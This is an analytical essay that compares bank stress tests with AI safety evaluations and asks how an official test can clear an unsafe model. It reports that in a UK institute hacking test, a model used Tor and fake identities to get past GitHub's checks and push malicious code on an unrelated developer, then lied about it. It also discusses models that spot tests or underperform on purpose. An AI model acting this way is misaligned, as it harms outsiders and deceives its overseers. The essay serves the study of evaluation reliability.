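Bank supervisors have a motive to be lenient when a bad result would expose their own past mistakes. AI testers have fewer past decisions to defend, but they face other pressures.

The American centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. ABC News reports that the centre hired and fired a director within days in April, that the next one resigned after a few months, and that it has had only an acting head since. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics worry that findings could be changed or toned down to suit the industry. Others think being close to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. By comparison, the Federal Reserve funds itself, and its governors serve terms of up to 14 years.

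A small budget can make a test lenient even if nobody interferes. The UK institute warned in July that lower-budget evaluations may understate what a model can do in a cyberattack, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

The UK institute has its own conflict of interest, because it relies on developers' cooperation to see models before release and so has a reason not to offend them. Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models for testing but objected that British and American tests were not standardised. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists building trust as one aim of publishing results, much as European supervisors did with their stress tests. The finding about GPT-6 Astra is a good sign that the institute has not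 given in to this pressure, at least not entirely.

The auditors under the White House accord may be in the most awkward position, because the companies they examine will choose and pay them. People who compare AI testing with finance often cite the credit rating agencies. Before 2008, banks that packaged mortgages into bonds paid the agencies to rate those bonds, and a few large banks supplied much of the business. The agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later collapsed, and pension funds relied on those ratings because the funds' rules required highly rated assets. The accord includes only six companies, so an auditor that loses one client could lose a sixth of the market.

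Developers also have some reason to want a strict tester, because praise from a weak one is worth little. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support.

### How a false pass would come to light

AIB needed rescue about four months after it passed its stress test, and Dexia needed it less than three months after passing. A bank without cash can't hide the fact for long, because its creditors ask for their money every day. An AI system faces no such daily check. If it gives a would-be attacker useful help, only the attacker will know, and perhaps the developer, from its logs.

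Outside testers are the most promising substitute. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies found a workaround in Fable 5 that opened up the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic disputed this. It reviewed a report that it believed was behind the export control order and found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Without the underlying report, it is hard to say who was right, but outsiders did find something soon after launch that pre-release testing had missed or had not considered serious. This was not a false pass, because no official body had published a pass.

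Some failures would take much longer to discover. If someone used a model to help plan a biological attack, investigators would have to find out that a model was involved, identify it, and work out whether the attacker could have succeeded without it. By then the developer might have replaced the model several times. A model might also behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, which is a separate technical problem.

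An invented example shows how little a quiet period proves. Suppose that 20% of the models that official testers have examined are unsafe, and that each unsafe model has a 5% chance per year of causing an incident that people notice and trace back to it. If developers retire models after nine months, an unsafe one has only a 3.8% chance of being found out. After nine quiet months, the chance that a given model is unsafe has fallen from 20% to

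0.2 × 0.962 ÷ (0.2 × 0.962 + 0.8) = 19.4%

If a weak bank in a crisis has a 60% chance of collapsing within nine months, the same calculation gives 9.1%. Nine months without a collapse would reduce doubt about the bank by more than half but barely reduce doubt about the model.

Markets also provide less of a check on official AI evaluations than on bank stress tests. A bank's lenders and shareholders have reason to question an official pass because their own money is at stake. Investors in an AI company care about its profits, but much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on outsiders, such as a hospital whose computers are shut down in a cyberattack. The company's share price is therefore weak evidence of whether its models are safe. Insurers that cover such losses would have a stronger reason to check, though they might simply rely on the official result.

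The bank comparison is still useful for weak safeguards, because thousands of people try to break them and some report what they find. These people may expose a false pass sooner than investors exposed SVB's problems. The comparison is much weaker for dangers that are rare, slow or hard to trace, because the first clear sign of a false pass could be the harm the test was meant to prevent.

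## How an AI evaluation can clear an unsafe system

A good result on an AI evaluation shows how one version of a model behaved in certain tests, and concluding that the model is safe requires further assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators think of ways a model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. If it can't, they infer that it lacks the dangerous ability. This inference is sound only if they thought of every important danger, chose tasks that accurately stand in for each one, and got the model to do its best.

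The result can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, if its developer gives the evaluators incomplete access or information, or if people use a different version from the one tested.

There are no official passes to examine, so the closest thing to a case study is an incident at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. A model that had done fairly well in its developer's tests attacked a stranger's software project.

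### The Mythos 5 incident

The model was Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the system card, which describes the company's own tests of the model, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 showed "more aligned behavior than models from other developers" and was roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model. AISI (2026) uses "aligned" to mean that a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. Anthropic also warned in the card that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals.

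Weeks later, AISI was measuring how well seven models could hack. Each had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network, an exercise known as capture the flag. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' classifiers. It ran the challenge 122 times, 43 of them with Mythos 5.

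In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried the permitted methods first and failed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it then concluded that its target got software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and looked for related projects. It chose one belonging to a developer who had nothing to do with the exercise. Mythos 5 used the Tor anonymity network to get round GitHub's sign-up checks, opened an account and proposed a change containing malicious code. It also emailed the developer to urge approval.

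Another programmer examined the change and warned that it was malicious. Mythos 5 then used fake identities to make it look safe, called the problem an "honest mistake", and tried to put the malicious code back while appearing to remove it. The developer never approved the change, and the model kept trying until it reached the limit on how much text it could process. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reported that Anthropic called this behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

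AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor on 28 July, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour. It later counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

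The set-up was partly to blame for the attacks. AISI had misconfigured some of the instructions, which made the task appear impossible within the rules, and had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. But some of the attacks came in runs with correct instructions. The missing classifiers matter more for judging the danger to the public than for judging Mythos 5's own conduct. Anthropic builds them into Fable 5, the sibling model on general release, but a classifier only blocks an attack once the model attempts it.

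### Dangers that nobody tested for

AISI found this behaviour by accident while measuring hacking ability, when its staff caught the attack through general security monitoring. If AISI had switched off internet access, the same 43 runs would probably have produced a hacking score and no sign that the model would deceive a stranger to improve that score.

Evaluators had looked for misbehaviour elsewhere. The AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research, and neither Opus 4.7 nor Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, spontaneously tried to. The institute called this its most encouraging finding but added that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models would undermine safety work. It also found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way at about twice the rate of an older model, Opus 4.6.

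The encouraging result may have been correct. A model can avoid interfering with safety research and still attack an outside programmer to finish a task, just as a bank can survive falling interest rates but fail when they rise.

Bank supervisors at least know most of the ways an economy can go wrong. People give AI models a far wider range of tasks, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model may find ways to cause harm that its evaluators never considered. They think evaluators might, with enough expert help, be able to anticipate what human criminals would do with a model, but they see no feasible way to anticipate what models would do on their own.

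### What a model says it would do

The easiest way to find out how a model would behave is to ask it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the institute's October report on the incident, checked whether the model's answers matched how it behaved.

During a long task, software periodically condenses the model's work so far into a summary, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then let Mythos 5 continue the task with a simulated internet. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the rules allowed it.

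With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that the attack was harmful and out of bounds. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications, so an evaluator who relied on its answers would have cleared an unsafe model. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still carried out or prepared an attack in 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models in the comparison, all except Anthropic's Opus 5.5, also frequently attacked in situations where they had said an attack would harm someone. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question, though. When the researchers asked just whether the developer was real, they found a clear mismatch only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

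Mythos 5 often justified its actions with poor arguments that the developer was part of the simulation. It inferred that an AI agent must be running the project because it contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Sometimes it argued that the environment must be artificial because the date was 2026, although the date was correct. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that allowed the model to continue. They suspect that training rewarded reasoning that helped to complete tasks, whether or not it was true, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to confirm this.

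Watching what a model does in a simulation is much better than asking it, but a simulation is still a stand-in for real use. Dexia's capital ratio was also a stand-in, and it could be accurate without showing whether the bank would run out of cash.

### At least this much

If a model breaks into a computer during a test, it can break into that kind of computer, but if it fails, either it lacks the ability or the testers didn't bring it out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that a test can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but never that it has no more than that.

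A good example is a test called CyberSecEval 2, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. Another group, Project Naptime, then built better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. With it, the same model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. The original test was an honest measurement, but its 5% result was far below what the model could do with better scaffolding.

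How fully testers must draw out a model's abilities depends on the danger they are assessing. If the danger is misuse by criminals, testers only have to be better than the criminals at drawing out those abilities. They can have advantages that criminals lack, such as a version without safety training, but they lose much of that advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights. To assess what a model might do by itself, testers would need to find something close to the limit of its abilities, and the model might deliberately underperform. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators have no principled way of knowing when they have reached that limit.

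The argument is logically correct but can sound too sweeping. A skilled team that spends months failing to get a model to do something has learned something about the model, though nobody can yet reliably quantify how much.

Later results mostly fit the argument. In the experiments after the July incident, Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code in only 8% of runs, but it reached its length limit for working text in 153 of its 200 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues think the rate could have been higher in longer runs. AISI had already warned that cheap tests can understate hacking ability.

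Difficult tests also become easier to pass over time. As of April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert hacking tasks, according to Basckeira, in *UK Government Confirms AI That Completes Corporate Network Attacks Autonomously*. By December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network that AISI had built (Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). Most of this change came from better models, so it is weaker evidence for Barnett and Thiergart's argument than the GPT-4 Turbo case. But once a model has completed the hardest available test, its score doesn't show how much more it could do.

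### When a model recognises a test

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested whether the July attack was a fluke. They ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target, and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody else.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
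| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum reports that the company thinks better training may have contributed. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may not behave well when it thinks the situation is real, so AISI could not tell how much of the improvement to believe.

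The two explanations are compatible, and the evidence so far doesn't separate them. Counting how often a model mentions a test is also a crude measure of whether it is aware of being tested. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 noted that the model did not always say so when it was aware of being evaluated. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified the exercise as an alignment test 45% of the time.

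The problem predates Mythos 5. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic described an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as its most aligned at the time and also found it far better than its predecessors at recognising tests. Banks can also prepare for a predictable stress scenario, but they have to do so before the test, while a model can change its behaviour during one.

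Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nothing was real, in which case the 32% figure exaggerates the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had also described real people as simulated. They also cite OpenAI, which found signs in 0.76% of its ordinary internal use that a model thought it was in a simulation.

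### No failures in 300 runs

Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 300 runs. Suppose for a moment that these runs were independent of one another and that the model has the same chance of failing, p, in each. The chance of seeing no failures is then

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the failure rate p is 1%, the chance of 300 runs without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher p makes this less likely, so after 300 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is about 1%.

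Three hundred runs without a failure put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. At a million uses a day, that bound still allows for 10,000 failures daily, though the true number could be zero.

| Independent runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Daily failures at that rate, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
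| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The runs were not fully independent, because the researchers ran each of the 100 scenarios three times. If a model always did the same thing in the same scenario, the repeats would add no information and the bound would be 3%. The right bound is probably between 3% and the figure for fully independent runs.

A bigger problem is that the calculation only covers uses that resemble the test runs. Most people never ask a model to hack anything, so the failure rate across ordinary use might be far below 1%. It might also be much higher in situations the evaluators left out.

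GPT-5.5, for example, delivered no malicious code in 500 runs, which on the same assumptions gives an upper bound of about 0.6%. But when Järviniemi and colleagues put it in Mythos 5's position, with the attack on the developer already under way, it frequently continued. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since the second experiment also counted preparations. They may also differ because of why GPT-5.5 stopped in the 500 runs. It mostly cited practical obstacles (see the last column of the earlier table), and a model that stops because it can't find a way in may carry on if given one.

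Different tests of the same model can produce very different rates of harmful behavior. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in one of AISI's 300 runs. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in Anthropic's simulations it took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Both tests showed an improvement, but a reader who saw only AISI's result would think the newer model was much safer than Anthropic's result suggests.

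Even a real fall in a model's failure rate does not guarantee less harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview appeared to be both its best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true. If a new model's failure rate is a tenth of the old one's but people give it 20 times as many unsupervised tasks, it will fail twice as many times in total. A more capable model can also do more damage with each failure.

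### What the developer provides

Outside evaluators depend heavily on the developer. AISI could switch off the classifiers only because Anthropic and OpenAI let it. Its researchers also had full access to the models' written reasoning, which they described as crucial to understanding the July incident. An evaluator without that access might have seen the same attack and had little idea why it happened.

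Developers can also withhold a model from official testing before release. eWeek reported in September that Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute to test before release. Anthropic may have had a good reason, since it had paused some outside hacking evaluations after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) shows that the institute had also paused its own riskiest tests and resumed most of its work only around the start of October. AISI had tested Mythos 5.1 by the time the October report came out, but only after users had access to it.

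An honest developer can supply wrong information by mistake. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking evaluations for cases in which its models had reached the real internet, and disclosed three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of records containing a fourth incident, from January. The company discovered the gap in August while preparing files for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. It then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

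An outside evaluator who relied on the July search would have got the number of incidents wrong, and could hardly have known it. The mistake came to light only during preparations for an outside review. Anthropic had also admitted, in a risk report on Mythos Preview, to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed a significant risk at that model's level of ability, but wrote that the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

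European banks likewise estimate their own losses in the official stress tests. Their supervisors can check those estimates against decades of records on how loans perform in recessions, but AI evaluators have no such records for checking a developer's figures.

### The version people use

AIB passed its 2010 stress test as if it had already raised €7.4 billion, which it hadn't. An AI evaluation can have a similar flaw if the tested model differs from the released one. One of the three Anthropic models that the AI Security Institute tested for signs of misalignment was a "pre-release snapshot" of Opus 4.5. Testing early is sensible because the developer can still act on the findings. But the developer can also keep training the model after the test, and each change makes the result a little less relevant.

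A model's capabilities can change greatly between versions that share a name. A month after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, AISI tested a newer version. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes the institute's finding that this version solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A hospital or power company reassured by the earlier failures would have needed to reassess its risk within weeks.

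AISI usually tests a model's hacking ability with its safeguards turned off, so the public version should be safer in that respect than the tested one. A result that does depend on safeguards no longer applies once the developer changes them.

Some models may never be officially tested, because governments concentrate on models that companies intend to release, and a company can use a stronger one internally for months. AISI warned after the July incident that capable agents can do harm in internal research settings by going beyond what anyone authorised, even if no outsider misuses them. Barnett and Thiergart argue that training and internal use of a powerful misaligned model could lead to a loss of control. If they are right, even a good test just before release could come too late.

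### What the tests have caught

Defenders of AI evaluations can answer much of this criticism well by pointing out that the tests keep finding real dangers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the institute discovered the attacks before the model's public release. OpenAI released the model anyway, but the public learned of a specific problem that ordinary use might not have revealed until somebody got hurt.

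Findings about hacking ability have also changed how companies release their models. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April because it was so good at hacking. It did the same with Mythos 5, which is available only by invitation for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The government's concerns about Fable 5 led to a stronger classifier before the model returned.

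The July incident also led AISI to tighten internet access and begin monitoring evaluations as they run. By August it had searched about 40,000 old records for similar behaviour. Anthropic tightened its own containment and monitoring. An evaluation should not endanger outsiders, but without this one the same behaviour would have been discovered later, in a model doing real work with nobody watching for it.

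Barnett and Thiergart would accept most of this. They think evaluations are worth running because the results can prove that a danger exists and give governments something concrete to act on. They object to using a clean result as proof of safety, and a list of dangers that tests have found doesn't address that objection.

Still, the list is a reason to give a clean result from AISI more weight than one from an evaluator that has never found anything wrong. In the earlier example of the strict and lenient bank tests, a pass meant more when the test caught 80% of weak banks than when it caught 10%. How much more weight AISI's result deserves depends on the share of unsafe models AISI catches, which nobody can calculate without knowing how many it has missed.

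## What would limit false assurance from an official AI evaluation

An evaluator can estimate how many unsafe models it misses by trying its methods on models that someone has deliberately made unsafe. AI researchers can train as many of these as they can afford, without telling the testers which models are unsafe. Bank supervisors can at best rerun a test on the accounts of banks that later failed, and there are few of those.

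### Testing the test

Several groups have tested auditors on models with planted flaws. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), four teams examined one model with a planted objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gave a team five models, two of which secretly underperformed on tests. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tried a light version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on three saboteurs and two benign models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an automated auditor identified the planted behaviour in 56 models.

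| Auditor | Flaws found | Sound models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: human teams | By 3 of 4 teams | None included |
| Taylor and colleagues: human team, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues: automated tool alone | 1 of 3 | – |
| Treutlein and colleagues: tool plus a human | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues: chat only | 35.5% of attempts | None included |
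| Sheshadri and colleagues: best extra tool | 58.0% of attempts | None included |

The results vary so much partly because some flaws are easier to find than others. Treutlein's saboteurs did not try to hide, while the people who built Taylor's models were trying to fool the testers. In *AuditBench*, the best tool found 86.6% of the flaws that researchers had planted by one method, but it helped much less with flaws planted by other methods. An evaluator would therefore need to publish a separate detection rate for each kind of flaw, and flaws that arise by accident in training may be easier or harder to find than planted ones.

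Readers could learn a lot from even a rough detection rate. Suppose that 20 out of 100 models are unsafe. An auditor that catches 58% of them and clears every safe model would pass, on average, 8.4 unsafe models and 80 safe ones, so 9.5% of the models that pass would be unsafe. With a detection rate of 35.5%, that share would be 13.9%.

False alarms also make a pass less informative. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an automated auditor that hadn't been told what to look for examined an ordinary model with no planted flaw. It reported a hidden flaw in 47% to 92% of attempts, depending on the instructions the model had received. Suppose 20% of models are unsafe, and an auditor catches 58% of those but also flags 47% of safe ones. A pass would then lower the reader's estimate of the chance that a model is unsafe only from 20% to 16.5%.

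This would mostly take staff time. Taylor's team spent 240 person-hours on five models over two phases and classified only two of the five correctly at the end. Treutlein's human auditor needed two hours for five models, though an automated agent had already generated about 2,100 test conversations. Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models and one team are too few to estimate error rates, so an official body would need a much larger collection. It would also have to keep some of the models secret, or developers could learn to beat the audit.

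### Evidence from outside the developer

The economist Til Schuermann writes in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026) that banks tend to be more optimistic than supervisors about how well the banks would withstand a shock. He wants banks and supervisors to build their own models, because the gap between their results is informative. Ireland's central bank took this approach when it hired BlackRock in 2011.

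The independent evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. It found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of such automation supported it. A reader who heard only that METR agreed would not know that it had found Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

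METR also reviewed the risk that the same model would sabotage its developer's work or otherwise act against the developer's interests. Reviewing the February version of Anthropic's report, METR (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough, since it had missed some minor misbehaviour. Reviewing the March version, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but added that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. An official who tests a model before release has no such evidence, and a few weeks without a major incident are in any case weak evidence about rare dangers.

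Outside reviewers are only partly independent if the developer decides what they see. Access can determine the result. In Anthropic's 2025 exercise, the only team that failed was the one without the training data. After its models attacked real systems during hacking tests, Anthropic agreed to let METR read records from beyond the period of the incidents and question employees in confidence. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, although Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as it needs. A government could put such rights into law so that an evaluator would not depend on the developer's goodwill.

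Some checks need much less from the developer. OpenAI took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI models, and had five of its own models write a new final reply to each. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of replies. Outsiders with ordinary access to a model could run a similar test, although they would have to pay to generate and grade the replies.

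### Starting from the disaster

A reverse stress test starts with a loss and looks for scenarios that would cause it, whereas an ordinary stress test calculates the loss from a given scenario. In its 2026 test, the ECB told banks to design a geopolitical scenario that would lower their capital ratio by three percentage points.

The hypothetical bank from earlier has risk-weighted assets of 400, so it would have to lose 12 for its ratio to fall by three points. One way is the recession in the original example, which took its ratio from 10% to 7%. Another is a rise in interest rates of half a percentage point, if the bank then has to sell its bonds, which have a duration of 6:

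400 × 6 × 0.005 = 12

The second is a far smaller shock than a recession, and a supervisor who tested only recessions with falling rates would miss it. Silicon Valley Bank might have found its own weakness this way if it had been willing to consider that its depositors would leave.

Reverse tests are a poor way to rank banks. The ECB warned that the results of its reverse test were not comparable with those of the usual EU-wide test, because each bank had chosen its own scenario. Schuermann thinks reverse tests are very good for discovering risks but less useful for deciding how much capital a bank needs.

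David Aikman, in his Systemic Risk Centre essay, recommends reverse tests along with sensitivity analysis. In a sensitivity analysis, banks report how their capital and liquidity respond to a series of separate shocks. For the hypothetical bank, each percentage-point rise in interest rates would reduce the market value of its bonds by 24. A reader who expects rates to rise by three points can calculate the loss without trusting the supervisor's scenario. The method can miss dangerous combinations of shocks, such as bond losses and nervous depositors, which is a good reason to run reverse tests as well.

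An AI evaluator can also start from a harm and search for the circumstances that lead to it. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) divided a real security incident into four steps and gave an AI tester a short description of the behaviour in each. The tester then invented scenarios that might produce the behaviour in another model. Some steps took far more attempts than others, so a search that makes few attempts and finds nothing is weak evidence of safety.

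That exercise had the advantage of hindsight. Evaluators find it much harder to imagine a disaster that hasn't happened. Anthropic has added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests because its models had behaved badly in a similar situation. It admits that its earlier tests "did not anticipate" the incidents.

Sensitivity analysis works better for AI than for banks, because a tester can restart a model from the same point with one fact changed. AISI did this after the July incident, and Anthropic did it with its own incidents. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, whereas Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that its target was real. A single failure rate for each model would not have shown this difference, which matters to anyone deciding what instructions and controls a model needs.

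However, the number of runs grows quickly. Five conditions with two settings each make 32 combinations, and testing each combination 300 times would take 9,600 runs.

### Settling the consequences first

Officials who decide what a bad result means only after seeing it may be tempted to treat it as unimportant. The 2009 US stress test reduced this temptation because the Treasury had already promised capital to any bank that needed it.

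A rule can also set the consequence of a test result in advance. The Federal Reserve's results automatically affect capital requirements, whereas the Bank of England and the ECB, as Schuermann notes, consider theirs alongside other factors when making a judgement. An automatic rule makes it harder to excuse a particular bank, but it gives banks more reason to contest the models and scenarios, as the lawsuit against the Federal Reserve showed.

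Before testing an AI model, a government could publish which results would delay its release, who would decide, and what the developer would have to fix. The US government had published no such plan when it restricted Fable 5.

Barnett and Thiergart propose much stricter rules, under which developers would have to list the assumptions behind a reassuring result and justify them to independent experts. If the justifications were inadequate, development would halt. This is a good way to prevent false assurance, because a model could no longer get a reassuring result just because nobody had looked into a danger. But they think several of these assumptions can't be justified at present, so their rules could amount to a ban on developing the most advanced models.

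Attaching consequences to results may also discourage officials from looking for bad news. Britain's AI Security Institute, which cannot block a release, has been fairly frank. Schuermann notes that supervisors may be reluctant to try unfamiliar scenarios when the results set capital requirements, which is why the Bank of England runs separate exploratory tests that don't affect those requirements. AI evaluators could do the same by attaching fixed consequences to a few well-understood tests and none to experimental ones.

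### When a finding should lapse

Schuermann argues that supervisors should test more often when risks and balance sheets change quickly, and suggests testing the largest banks every year and the next tier every two years. Either interval would be too long for AI models, which can gain major abilities within weeks.

An official finding should also lapse before its expiry date if the evidence behind it changes. In July 2026, Anthropic described the attacks on real systems as closer to operational failures, since its models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. Any official finding that relied on the July explanation should have lapsed in September.

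Evaluators' judgements about their own work also go out of date. AISI had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access and admitted after the July incident that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

A sensible list of conditions would include a new version of the model, a change to the safeguards, access to new tools, a serious incident, and an error in the evidence. It should also include a better method of drawing out the model's abilities, even if the model hasn't changed.

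Frequent expiry is expensive for evaluators, who have to repeat their tests, and awkward for customers. A hospital that has built its records system around a model can't replace it quickly. A lapsed finding means only that nobody knows whether it still holds, but many people will take it to mean the model failed. A routine expiry date should cause less alarm than a sudden withdrawal, so evaluators have good reason to set short dates and reserve withdrawals for serious cases.

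### Comparing findings with what happened

Camara and colleagues checked European stress tests by comparing predicted loan losses with actual ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did something similar for OpenAI's models. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of replies that contained a problem such as deception to forecast how often it would occur in real use.

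For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and froze the forecasts before looking at the data from real use. They also tested the method on earlier releases. Among kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for a conventional test built from difficult prompts.

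The method was less accurate at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming the rates had not changed since the previous model. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, a form of cheating that Williams and colleagues expected in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but found in 35.2, about 21 times as many.

Publishing that error was useful because it showed readers how wrong such a forecast can be. Official evaluators could record a forecast before release and, six months later, publish how it compared with what happened. They would need data from the developer, and users might reasonably object to a government body examining their conversations, even with names removed.

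Such comparisons work only for behaviour that is common enough to count. OpenAI's study covered ordinary chats and left out business customers and its coding product. The study could not have checked a forecast about an event that might happen once a decade. For rare and serious failures, the best substitute is a public account of what the tests missed. Anthropic gave one when it wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

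### Rewriting "passed safety testing"

The easiest safeguard is to describe a result accurately. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues reported "no confirmed instances of research sabotage" in four models. Readers can tell from that wording what the testers looked for and failed to find. In its report on the July incident, AISI also described the test conditions and wrote that it could not yet say how likely the behaviour was elsewhere.

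Feldberg distinguishes between disclosing a stress test's results and disclosing its models, and warns that too much detail about the models makes the test easy to game. This suggests that an AI evaluator can publish a test's conditions and results but keep the questions secret.

Suppose that an evaluator issues this notice about an invented model:

> Model X has passed safety testing. It has no dangerous hacking abilities, its safeguards are robust, and it behaves as intended.

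A version that stays within the evidence might read:

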